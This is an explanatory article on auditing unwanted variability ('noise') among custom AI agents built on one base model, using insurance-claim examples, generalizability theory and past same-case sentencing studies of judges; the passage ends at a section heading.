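# Measuring unwanted variability among user-built AI agents that make the same decision

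## Why agents built on one model can decide the same case differently

Many companies that pay for access to a large AI model now let their employees build custom agents on it. A custom agent is a copy of a general AI model that a user has given its own instructions, documents, tools or memory. The employee then uses it repeatedly for one kind of work, such as answering complaints or assessing claims. The person who wrote the instructions is the agent's builder, and the underlying model, which many custom agents may share, is the base model. When several custom agents decide the same kind of question, the answer can depend on whose agent received the case. Researchers have long studied how decisions depend on which judge, underwriter or doctor makes them, and most of the vocabulary for this variability comes from that work.

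Suppose a household insurer receives a claim for $4,800 after a washing-machine hose leaked into a kitchen. The claimant sends photographs, a plumber's note and receipts for part of the loss. Two claims handlers, Ana and Ben, have each built an agent on the same base model. Ana told hers to settle small claims quickly and to accept photographs where the claimant has no receipt. Her agent pays $4,600. Ben told his to look for signs of slow leakage, which the policy excludes, and to deduct for the age of the flooring. His agent pays $2,900. Both agents worked as instructed, but the claimant would receive $1,700 more if the claim went to Ana's agent instead of Ben's.

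### What a builder can change

A language model computes its answer from all the text it receives, called its context. In a custom agent, the claim is only part of that text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, represents an agent's state as S = (G, C, M, Tools, E), where G is the user's goal, C is the conversation so far, M is the material the agent has retrieved or remembered, Tools are the tools available to it, and E is the condition of the outside world, such as the records in a database. The software builds a context from this state and passes it to the model. Ana's and Ben's agents use the same model and receive the same claim, but almost everything else in their states may differ.

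Commercial products let builders choose most of these settings. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team sets up by defining the steps, connecting the tools, adding files and skills, and choosing which actions need a person's approval. One example is an agent that scores sales leads against the team's own rubric, so two teams with different rubrics could score the same lead differently by design.

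| What the builder sets | Two possible choices | How the payout could move |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Protect customer loyalty, or guard against overpayment | Doubtful items go to the claimant or to the company |
| Threshold | Accept photographs up to $1,000, or up to $200 | The same item without a receipt passes or fails |
| Examples | Past claims that the company paid in full, or past claims that it cut for wear | The model imitates the examples, even where they fit the new claim badly |
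| Documents | This year's claims manual, or last year's | A different exclusion or price list applies |
| Tools | A repair-cost database, or none | One agent checks a quotation that the other accepts |
| Memory | Corrections from a lenient user, or from a strict one | Old corrections carry over to new claims |

An agent's memory changes, and it is harder for a manager to inspect than a threshold in the instructions. According to OpenAI, workspace agents remember what they have learned, users can correct them in conversation, and a team can duplicate an agent for a new workflow. Two identical copies could therefore come to decide the same case differently even if no one edits their instructions. BBVA, a Spanish bank, is planning with OpenAI a digital "alter ego" that learns how each employee works and remembers that employee's projects. An assistant that learns well from an employee who is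 strict about undocumented losses will be strict about them too.

Some changes in wording barely affect a model's decisions. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports tests of eight language models on institutional tasks with explicit rules, in which emotive narrative in the case left decisions almost unchanged. The effect, measured by Cohen's h (the distance between two proportions), was 0.003, or about 0.15 percentage points around an even split of yes and no. The paper compares this with human framing effects of 0.3 to 0.8, or roughly 15 to 36 points, but those come from other experiments, not from people judging the same scenarios. It also cites work in which moral framing and the stated source of a text did influence models. The result is reassuring about claimants' emotive letters, but less so about differences between builders. A model that follows its rules closely will apply Ana's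 receipt limit in her agent and Ben's in his, so any difference between the limits will carry through to the payouts.

### How many agents employees build

The available figures on how widely people build their own agents are company statements, mostly from OpenAI, which sells a tool for doing so. OpenAI calls a custom agent that a user makes inside ChatGPT a "GPT", and a similar workspace a "Project". In *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), OpenAI reported that about 20% of all messages from its Enterprise customers went through a custom GPT or a Project, and that these tools had about 19 times as many weekly users as at the start of the year. It also reported that BBVA regularly used more than 4,000 GPTs.

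In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported a larger total: BBVA's employees had created more than 20,000 GPTs, and teams frequently used about 4,000 of them. By then, more than 100,000 employees had access to ChatGPT Enterprise, up from 11,000 before the expansion (OpenAI, 2025). The count of GPTs in frequent use may be out of date, since it matches the 2025 figure despite this growth in access.

These numbers don't show how many of the agents decide the same kind of question. One of BBVA's best-known GPTs, a legal assistant, drafts replies to about 40,000 inquiries a year from branch managers, and its drafts may well be more consistent than those of nine lawyers working separately. The risk comes from agents that overlap, and the way the bank's staff build GPTs makes some overlap likely. Employees made over 2,900 GPTs in the first five months, and in OpenAI's account of that period, the bank's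 head of AI adoption described how staff find a colleague's GPT and "build on it with their own ideas". This spreads good work but also produces groups of agents that do nearly the same job with slightly different instructions.

### Bias and noise

Bias is an average error in one direction, shared by the judgments under study. Noise is unwanted variability in judgments of the same case. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates the difference with a shooting range. A team is biased if its shots all land close together but to one side of the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter around it.

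The two combine in a simple way. Take one claim with a correct payout T, and let agent i pay xᵢ, so that its error is eᵢ = xᵢ − T. The bias is the mean of these errors and the noise is their standard deviation. Mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, then splits exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The cross-term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Suppose the correct payout is $4,000 and four agents pay $3,000, $3,400, $4,200 and $4,600. Their mean is $3,800, so the bias is −$200 and its square is 40,000. The squared deviations from $3,800 average 400,000, which makes the noise about $632. Adding the squared bias and the squared noise gives a mean squared error of 440,000. A company that corrected the average without reducing the scatter would remove only about 9% of that total. The identity holds for each claim separately, and the shared error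 can differ between claims.

The equation requires a correct answer, which an insurance contract often supplies, at least in principle. Hai-Jew (2023) reports in *Book review* that Kahneman and colleagues accept that the equation does not extend to evaluative judgments, where a true value is hard to define. Noise can still be measured in those cases, because measuring it requires only several judgments of the same problem.

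Noise has parts of its own. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial that applies the book to cancer treatment, give the book's identity as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², and count occasion noise as a subset of pattern noise. Separating that subset, and keeping the name "pattern noise" for the stable remainder, gives three terms:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

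The payout of agent i on claim j in run k is xᵢⱼₖ = cⱼ + Lᵢ + Pᵢⱼ + Oᵢⱼₖ. The term cⱼ is the average payout on that claim across all agents and runs, L is the agent's general leniency, P is its particular reaction to that claim, and O is the variation from run to run. If L, P and O each average zero and are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance around the claim averages. Estimating the three components from real decisions takes repeated runs and some care.

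Level noise is the variation between agents in how lenient or severe they are on average. If Ana's agent pays 10% more than Ben's across all the claims, that difference is level noise. For yes-or-no decisions, an agent's level is the share of cases it approves, and level noise is the standard deviation of those shares. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the example of magistrates who grant or refuse bail. In custom agents, the most likely sources of level noise are general instructions, such as the role, the threshold, or a sentence about when to give the customer the benefit of the doubt.

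Pattern noise is the disagreement between agents on particular cases that remains after removing each agent's average leniency. Suppose Ana's agent pays $5,000 on a leak and $1,000 on a theft, while Ben's pays $4,000 on the same leak and $2,000 on the same theft. Both average $3,000, so there is no level noise, but each claimant's payout still differs by $1,000 depending on the agent. Perhaps Ana attached a memo about fraudulent theft claims and Ben attached one about slow leaks. Documents and examples seem especially likely to cause pattern noise because they apply to only some claims.

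Occasion noise is the difference between repeated runs of one agent on one case. In a human example from Kahneman's book, retold by The Conversation, a fingerprint analyst with only the print to go on calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. In agents, one cause is random sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software usually draws one at random. Hydari and Iqbal trace how one different draw can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result and so changes the context for the next step. In their customer-support example, one run asks the customer a question, another checks the account and a third recommends escalation to a person. Fixing the random draw does not remove all occasion noise, because live databases change and the provider's computing conditions vary.

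Agents built on the same model can share its biases. If the model underestimates the cost of flooring, every agent without a price list may underestimate it too, and their payouts will agree. Agreement among these agents is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among people who trained in different places. Reducing noise brings the payouts closer together without necessarily bringing them closer to what the policy owes.

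### Which differences an organisation wants

Noise is defined as unwanted variability, and not all variability is unwanted. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Nesterak asked where reducing noise should not be the goal, and Kahneman named film reviewers, creative work, and teams whose members bring different expertise to parts of a problem. Noise in Kahneman's sense arises mainly where an organisation makes judgments and wants them to be consistent.

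A difference between custom agents' answers is wanted when it follows from a real difference between the cases that the organisation accepts as relevant, and unwanted when it follows only from whose agent got the case. Two leaks may deserve different payouts because one customer bought cover for accidental damage and the other did not, or because plumbers charge more in one city. They should not get different payouts just because one claim went to Ben's agent and Ben distrusts photographs.

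To test whether a payout depends on which agent handles the claim, a company can give the same claim to another agent, with every accepted fact unchanged, and see whether the payout changes. For example, an agent in a coastal branch might allow more for repairs because its builder attached local price lists. The higher payout is right for coastal claims, but if a coastal claim went to an inland agent without the lists, the claimant would get less for no reason the company would defend. The company wants payouts to reflect local prices, but this one wouldn't, because the lists are attached to one person's agent instead of to the claim's location.

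The organisation has to decide which differences it accepts, preferably before it looks at any results, since almost any disagreement can look like local judgment afterwards. Sometimes it has never done so. If the company has no policy on photographs, for example, Ana and Ben have each made a rule that their employer should have made, and comparing their agents will show that a policy is missing but not what it should be. The organisation also has to decide how much consistency is worth giving up for a better local fit.

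### Why the disagreement stays out of sight

In daily work, only one agent normally handles a claim. Ana's agent pays $4,600, gives its reasons, and closes the file. Ben's agent would have paid $2,900, but it never receives the claim, so nobody sees the difference. Noise is a property of a set of judgments, so it cannot show in a single decision, although bias can, as Kahneman told Nesterak.

Human organisations also fail to notice that their staff decide the same case differently, and sometimes an accident reveals it. *Noise*, in Harvard Business Review, describes a longtime customer of a global financial services firm who mistakenly sent the same application file to two offices. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor. Without such accidents, managers tend to underestimate the variation.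 Executives at the insurer that Kahneman's team studied expected differences of about 10% between underwriters, but the study found about 55%.

The way people build agents may make the problem worse. OpenAI describes the process as testing an agent "until it works the way you expect". Ana and Ben will each test their agent on claims they remember and correct it until it pays what they would have paid. Both agents will then seem reliable, because each builder has removed the disagreements they could see. But Ana and Ben still disagree with each other, and their agents now reproduce that disagreement faster than they could themselves.

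Ordinary monitoring helps only a little. Administrators of workspace agents can inspect each agent's configuration, updates and runs, and builders can see how many people use their agents. This would show that two agents have different instructions, but not how the difference affects payouts. Comparing average payouts would catch some level noise if the agents receive similar claims, but could miss pattern noise entirely. A same-case audit measures the variation directly by having many judges or agents decide identical cases independently. It can begin before anyone has worked out the correct payout, because when judgments of the same case differ, at least some of them must be wrong.

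## How to split disagreement into its sources

A manager can't tell what to change from the overall size of the disagreement in a same-case audit, because different sources of disagreement call for different remedies. The source may be a lenient threshold (level noise), a document that one builder attached (pattern noise) or random variation between runs (occasion noise). The auditor therefore has to design the test so that these three types of noise can be told apart in the data.

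### Every agent, every case, at least twice

In a crossed design, every sampled agent decides every sampled case at least twice. If agents skip cases or decide them only once, the audit merges sources of variation that it should separate.

Suppose each agent decides only the claims it normally receives. If Ana's agent pays $6,000 on average and Ben's pays $4,000, Ana's may be more lenient or may have received claims for larger losses, and we can't tell which from the payouts alone. Giving both agents the same claims rules out the second explanation. It takes several shared claims to see whether the gap persists, because a gap on just one could come from general leniency or from a reaction to something in that claim.

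The second run is needed because a surprising payout could be the agent's consistent response to a claim or the result of one unlucky random draw. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how changes to the wording of test items affect language models. It ran each version of each item only once, so the part of the variation it attributed to wording also includes variation between runs, and the paper calls that part an upper bound. An insurer that skips the repeats will likewise be able to measure only the sum of pattern and occasion noise.

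The runs must also be independent. An agent with a memory may recall its first answer and repeat it, so the tester should start each run in a new conversation from the same saved state. Freezing the databases also makes the comparison cleaner, but it will make occasion noise look smaller than in daily work, where records change between runs.

### Generalizability theory

The usual method for analysing a crossed design is generalizability theory, which educational researchers use to measure how much a score depends on the rater and the essay question as well as on the student. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the method through an imaginary investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. The people are the object of measurement, meaning what the scores should distinguish. The essay questions and the raters are facets,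 which are sets of similar conditions under which Smith could take the measurement.

Older test theory splits a score into a true score and a single error term. Generalizability theory gives each facet, and each combination of facets, its own variance, called a variance component. In Smith's invented data, the component for questions is 0.06 and the component for raters is 0.02, so the questions differ more in difficulty than the raters do in strictness.

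For the insurer, the claims are the object of measurement, and agents and runs are the facets. The four components are the variance between claims and the squares of level, pattern and occasion noise. The same data could serve another purpose. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) makes AI models the object, to examine whether a model's position would hold up under a different benchmark or a different scaffold (the software around the model). A model's unusual result on one benchmark then counts as error. A reliability figure from such an analysis means little unless the reader knows what the scores were meant to distinguish.

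### A worked example

Three agents value three claims twice each. The table gives both valuations in thousands of dollars.

| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C | Agent's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8, 10 | 14, 16 | 26, 28 | 17 |
| Agent 2 | 7, 9 | 19, 21 | 31, 33 | 20 |
| Agent 3 | 12, 14 | 24, 26 | 30, 32 | 23 |
| Claim's mean | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

The differences within each pair of runs measure occasion noise. Each run lies 1 above or below its pair's mean, so the sample variance within each pair is (1² + 1²)/(2 − 1) = 2.

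Pattern noise appears in the difference between each pair's mean and the value predicted from the agent's general leniency. Agent 1 averages 3 below the overall mean, so its predicted valuations are 7, 17 and 27. Its actual means are 9, 15 and 27, so the differences are 2, −2 and 0. The differences are −2, 0 and 2 for agent 2, and 0, 2 and −2 for agent 3. The squares of these nine differences add up to 24. Multiplying by 2, the number of runs, and dividing by (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4 degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 12, which still contains some occasion noise.

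The agents' means differ from the overall mean by −3, 0 and 3. The squares of these deviations add up to 18. Each mean averages six valuations and there are two degrees of freedom, so the mean square is 18 × 6/2 = 54. The claims' means differ from the overall mean by −10, 0 and 10, so their mean square is 200 × 6/2 = 600. Subtraction then gives each component.

| Source | Mean square | What the mean square estimates | Component |
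|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 600 | occasion + 2 × pattern + 6 × case | (600 − 12)/6 = 98 |
| Agents (level) | 54 | occasion + 2 × pattern + 6 × level | (54 − 12)/6 = 7 |
| Agent and claim together (pattern) | 12 | occasion + 2 × pattern | (12 − 2)/2 = 5 |
| Runs (occasion) | 2 | occasion | 2 |

The subtractions are needed because an average over a few claims is itself noisy. The plain variance of the three agents' means is 9, but only 7 of that is level noise. The other 2 arises because each agent valued only three claims, too few for its reactions to them to average out. Without the subtractions, the company would wrongly attribute some of the pattern and occasion noise to the agents' general instructions.

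System noise squared is 7 + 5 + 2 = 14, so system noise is √14 = 3.74, or $3,740. If the valuations follow a normal distribution, the average gap between two agents' valuations of the same claim is 2/√π times system noise, or about 1.13 × $3,740 ≈ $4,200. That is 21% of the mean claim of $20,000. The actual gaps between agents in the table average slightly more, about $4,600. This example uses three agents to show the arithmetic, and a real estimate would need far more.

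### Ranking claims and putting a price on them

Agents can agree about which claims are larger and still disagree about what to pay. Generalizability theory has a coefficient for each kind of consistency. The relative one, called the generalizability coefficient, leaves out level noise, because an agent that adds $3,000 to every claim doesn't change their order:

relative coefficient = 98/(98 + 5 + 2) = 0.93

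The absolute one, which Brennan calls the index of dependability, counts all the noise:

absolute coefficient = 98/(98 + 7 + 5 + 2) = 98/112 = 0.875

The absolute version is the right one for payouts because a claimant receives an amount, not a rank. The relative version would suit an insurer that has one agent rank all the month's claims and sends the top twenty to an inspector. If the insurer instead divided the claims among several agents and merged their scores into one list, the relative version would no longer be suitable, because claims given to an agent that tends to score high would move up the list and level noise would distort the ranking too.

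Human and AI raters can be inconsistent in different ways. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared scores from two trained examiners and seven AI models on 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. On story-writing tasks, the variance in average strictness was 0.036 for the AI raters and 0.091 for the examiners, so the AI raters would have looked more consistent on averages alone. But the remaining variance, which reflects disagreement about particular essays together with any random variation, was 0.311 for the AI raters and 0.068 for the examiners. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.71 for AI raters and 0.81 for examiners. The AI raters were different models, some from as early as 2023, so these numbers don't carry over to custom agents on a current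 base model.

### Why a high coefficient can hide a costly difference

The agents differ by about $4,200 on a typical claim, even though their coefficient of 0.875 is above the 0.8 that Song and colleagues use as their benchmark for adequate reliability.

Both figures are correct, but the coefficient compares the noise with the spread of the claims, which here run from about $10,000 to about $30,000. If the same agents, with the same noise, judged more similar claims, so that the variance between claims fell from 98 to 14, the coefficient would fall to 14/28 = 0.5. If that variance rose to 686, the coefficient would rise to 686/700 = 0.98. The average gap would stay at $4,200 in both cases. An auditor could therefore raise the coefficient without improving any agent, by adding a few very small claims and a few very large ones.

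Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same weakness in a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the model got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, yet KR-20 was almost the same for its verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523). In simulations with the same error rate, widening the range of quality among the answers raised the average coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The coefficient therefore mostly reflects the set of answers rather than the model's accuracy.

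An insurer should therefore report the typical gap in dollars first. Adding the coefficient is useful only if the report also gives the spread of the claims.

### What repeated runs of one agent can't measure

A builder who checks an agent by running it several times on the same claim will measure only occasion noise, because the agent's leniency and its reaction to the claim are the same in every run. An agent can look reliable because its answers barely change, yet still disagree with other agents. After a thousand runs each on claim B, agent 1's average would be close to $15,000 and agent 3's close to $25,000, so they would still differ by about $10,000.

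Each agent in the example would do very well on such a test, with a run-to-run reliability across the claims of about (98 + 5)/(98 + 5 + 2) = 0.98, because its peculiar reactions are counted as part of the signal. Extra runs would not help the claimant much either. If every agent paid the average of five runs, system noise would fall only from $3,740 to about $3,520.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes this point with simulated scores for 120 written requests by learners of English. Four wordings of the scoring instructions, three models and five runs gave 7,200 scores. Reliability between runs of one combination of wording and model was 0.91 to 0.94. With differences between wordings and models counted as error, a single score had a relative coefficient of 0.74 and an absolute coefficient of 0.67. Five runs of one combination raised the relative coefficient only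 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances that generated these data, so the results illustrate the logic but are not evidence of how large the effects are in real models.

In the extreme case, a model repeats its scores exactly, as one did when it scored 20 answers twice in an earlier pilot of Zhu's. Run-to-run reliability is then exactly 1, however bad the scores are. Zhu then simulated a model that never varies under one wording but does vary between wordings. When the simulated model scored each of 210 answers under three wordings, the estimated effect of wording was correct on average, but estimates from individual simulated studies varied widely.

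Differences between repeated runs can account for a small share of the total variance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prompts on each of twelve models and repeated each combination. For the originality of the ideas, prompts accounted for 36% of the variance, models for 41% and combinations of the two for 12%. Only 11% arose between runs of the same model on the same prompt. For the number of ideas, that share was 34%. The split evidently depends on what the researcher measures, so an insurer can't assume that percentages from a study of creative writing apply to its own agents.

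### Yes-or-no decisions and kappa

Many agents approve or refuse instead of naming an amount. For these agents, the simplest measure is pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of agents that decide the same case differently. If seven of ten agents approve a claim and three refuse it, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%. The average over all cases is the chance that two agents picked at random would decide a case differently.

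Pairwise disagreement can be split the same way as the payouts. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the squared difference between two answers is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. The disagreement rate between agents is therefore twice the square of the system noise, and the rate between two runs of one agent is twice the square of the occasion noise. If two different agents disagree on 16% of claims and an agent disagrees with itself on 6%, the other 10 percentage points come from level and pattern noise, which depend on whose agent received the claim.

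Some agreement would occur by chance. Two agents that each approve 95% of claims at random will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that the agents' overall approval shares would produce by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa's correction for chance causes problems when nearly all the answers are the same. In each row below, two agents decide 100 claims and disagree on 10, five in each direction.

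| Claims each agent approves | Both approve | Both refuse | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 80 | 75 | 15 | 68% | 0.69 |
| 90 | 85 | 5 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 95 | 90 | 0 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In every row, ten claimants would get a different decision from the other agent, yet kappa falls from 0.80 to below zero. When both agents approve the same share p of claims, kappa equals 1 − d/(2p(1 − p)), where d is the disagreement rate. The absolute coefficient has the same form, since 0.875 is 1 − 14/112. Both divide the noise by the total variation, so kappa falls when almost every answer is yes, because the same noise is divided by a smaller total.

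The low kappa in the last row reflects the fact that these two agents never refuse the same claim, which would worry a company that relies on refusals to stop fraud. But a manager who compared kappas between a department that approves half its claims and one that approves 95% would mostly be comparing approval rates.

Kappa can also understate disagreement caused by a difference in leniency. If two agents agree on 80 of 100 claims and each approves 60, kappa is 0.58. If they still agree on 80 but one approves 70 and the other 50, kappa is 0.60, even though the same agent is now the more lenient one in all 20 disagreements. The unequal approval shares lower the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa. An audit should report the pairwise disagreement and each agent's approval share before kappa.

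Lopsided answers are common. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a safety benchmark on which about 94% of the models' responses were safe. Disagreement was concentrated in the remaining, borderline responses. The choice among three AI judges contributed 43.8% of the variance, and the judges' different reactions to particular items contributed another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5%.

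Those percentages, however, describe the error in the benchmark's average score, not in a single verdict. Variation between runs was large for individual items, but averaging over the many items and repeats in Messing's design removed almost all of it. A claimant gets one decision, so the insurer has to count all of the occasion noise.

### Who decides which agents are interchangeable

All these calculations assume that the agents in the audit are alternatives to one another. In generalizability theory, the investigator decides which conditions are acceptable, and these make up the "universe of admissible observations". In Brennan's example, one investigator might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while another might want high-school teachers. Neither is wrong, but their results apply to different groups of raters.

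For AI systems, the share of variance attributed to prompts can depend heavily on which prompts the analysis includes. Messing counts differences in an agent's system prompt, tools and control loop as differences between prompts, and requires the prompts in one analysis to share the same task or rubric, answer format and level of reasoning. On a multiple-choice test, four prompts that met this standard gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt, which Messing excluded, left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

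Researchers disagree about which prompt differences to treat as separate factors. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates the retrieval of documents as samples from one universe of common strategies. Messing would treat a switch to step-by-step reasoning as a separate factor, because it may change what the test measures. Kishore calls a prompt that adds a criterion "a different instrument, not a different prompt", but also warns against near-identical wordings, because they conceal the variation that a study is meant to measure.

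Under Kishore's rule, Ana's and Ben's agents are different instruments, because Ben's deducts for the age of the flooring and Ana's has no such instruction. A researcher studying the effect of wording would have good reason to leave one of them out. The insurer can't leave either out if its system sends each new claim to whichever agent is free, because it is already using them as substitutes, and a claimant's payout can depend on which one handles the claim. The audit should include every agent that could have received the case, however much their instructions differ. If commercial claims always go to a separate team, that team's agents can have their own criteria and audit.

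The company, not the builders, should set the rule on flooring, as with the policy on photographs. An auditor who can drop awkward agents can change the result as much as Messing's fifth prompt would have. The company should therefore settle the list of agents before the test and, if it later excludes one, publish the results with and without it.

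## Same-case studies of judges and underwriters

A defendant in a US federal court does not choose the judge, so the judges of one court are alternatives to one another, like the insurer's agents. In 1974 the judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ran a same-case audit of themselves in which 50 of them sentenced the same defendants from the same files (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*).

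### Fifty judges and the same twenty defendants

The judges received five presentence reports a week for six weeks. A presentence report is a probation officer's account of the crime and the defendant's record and circumstances. The first twenty reports came from the circuit's own files, and staff changed only identifying details such as names and dates.

To choose these cases, the researchers picked twenty categories of crime, which covered 73% of the defendants the circuit had sentenced in the 1973 fiscal year. Seventeen were common, and the organisers added bribery, securities fraud and perjury to include more white-collar crime. The chief probation officers then looked for cases that would not strike a judge as unusual. The judges on the organising committee took no part in approving the cases, and no judge received a defendant they had already sentenced.

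| Case | Most lenient sentence | Median | Most severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate lending and tax offences | 3 years in prison | 10 years and a $50,000 fine | 20 years and a $65,000 fine |
| Bank robbery | 5 years in prison | 10 years | 18 years and a $5,000 fine |
| Sale of heroin | 1 year in prison | 5 years | 10 years |
| Transporting stolen securities | 1 year on probation | 3 years on probation | 3 years in prison |

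The disagreement extended beyond the two most extreme judges in each case. This matters because a range depends only on those two judges and tends to widen as more judges take part. In both the extortion case and the bank robbery, at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six others gave 5 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison at all. That disagreement remains in 12 cases after excluding the five most severe and the five most lenient sentences in each.

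Parole would have narrowed some of these gaps. In the extortion case, the earliest possible parole ranged from one year to six years and eight months into the sentence. But parole could not help a defendant sent to prison when another judge would have given probation.

Each range describes a single defendant. Partridge and Eldridge's range of five to 18 years is for a man in his early twenties who had three previous convictions and faced further robbery charges. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), strategy+business' review of the book *Noise*, gives it as the range for American bank robbers in general, a reading Partridge and Eldridge had warned against.

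### Were a few severe judges responsible?

Partridge and Eldridge tested whether a few harsh judges had caused the spread by ranking 50 judges from 1, the most severe, to 50 in each of the 13 cases with the most usable sentences. Only two judges were consistently severe, and one was consistently lenient. The average ranks of 29 judges were within three places of the middle, but 26 of those 29 were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. One judge with an average rank of 27 gave the most lenient sentence in one case and the second most severe in another.

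The judges' published average ranks allow a rough estimate of level noise, the steady differences in severity between judges. If no judge were generally harsher or more lenient than the others, averages over 13 cases would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 places. The actual standard deviation is about 6. After subtracting the variance expected by chance, as in the worked example of the insurer's agents, level noise accounts for about a tenth of the variance in ranks, and pattern and occasion noise make up the rest. Ranks ignore the size of the differences between sentences, so the split could be different if measured in years of prison.

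Each judge sentenced each defendant only once, so the study can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Partridge and Eldridge suggest that every judge might have had a rational and consistent explanation for all 13 sentences. The data fit that suggestion, but they would also fit judges whose sentences varied a good deal from day to day.

Experience did not explain the disagreement, since the 32 judges appointed before 1969 disagreed among themselves about as much as the others did. Geography explained little of it either. Judges in the Eastern District of New York were probably somewhat more severe than the rest, but judges differed much more within districts than between them.

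The last ten cases tested narrower explanations. Half the judges received one version of each file and half received another that differed in one respect, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or stood trial. Judges disagreed about how some of these facts should affect a sentence. When asked about a defendant convicted by a jury, 19 of 47 said they would have given a lighter sentence after a guilty plea and 24 said they would not. But sentences varied about as much in one version as in the other, and Partridge and Eldridge concluded that settling such questions one at a time would do little to reduce disagreement. With only about 25 judges on each version, they could have missed a modest effect. Still, until the insurer has tested a rule on photographs, it should not expect one to remove most of the difference between Ana's and Ben's agents.

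### A national survey of judges

Five years later, interviewers visited 264 federal judges across the country as part of research for a proposed commission on sentencing guidelines. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues analysed the answers of 208 of them in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981). Each judge sentenced 16 invented offenders, described by seven facts. The crime was bank robbery or fraud. The offender was young or older, had no record or a long one, was a principal or an accomplice, and had pleaded guilty or gone to trial. The other two facts were the amount of money and, for robbery, whether a weapon was used or, for fraud, whether the offender belonged to a criminal organisation. The judges stated how long each offender should actually serve, so parole did not affect the comparison.

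The paper divides the variance in sentences into three parts.

| Decision | Differences between cases | Judges' general severity | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

According to Clancy and colleagues, the last column contains two kinds of interaction, meaning effects that depend on something else. One is judges' different reactions to particular facts, and the other is combinations of facts that matter to judges generally, such as a guilty plea that helps an accomplice but not a principal. For prison terms, though, their figures show that the 34% is all disagreement between judges, made up of pattern noise and occasion noise. The line for differences between cases uses 15 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of cases, so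 it already includes every difference between the 16 average sentences.

The same figures give the noise in years. The mean square is 116 for judges and 12 for the interactions, and each judge sentenced 16 cases:

level noise² = (116 − 12)/16 = 6.5, so level noise is about 2.5 years

pattern noise² + occasion noise² = 12, or about 3.5 years together

system noise = √(6.5 + 12) ≈ 4.3 years

The average prison term was seven years. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put the expected difference between two of these judges' sentences for the same case at about four years.

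Level noise was about a third of the squared system noise in this study, compared with about a tenth in the Second Circuit study. The difference may come partly from using years instead of ranks and partly from the wider sample, since southern judges gave substantially heavier sentences than others. But in both studies, most of the disagreement was about particular cases.

The largest identifiable source of that disagreement was the type of crime. Judges' different views of robbery and fraud accounted for 11.7% of all the variance in prison terms, and their different views of a criminal record accounted for another 4.8%. The interviewers also asked the judges what each of four sentences was meant to achieve. A majority named the same goal in only four of the 16 cases. In about half the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave longer terms than judges who hoped for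 rehabilitation. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentences, so some of the goals may have been after-the-fact justifications. The builder of a custom agent, by contrast, writes the goal into the instructions before the agent processes any case.

### The insurance audit

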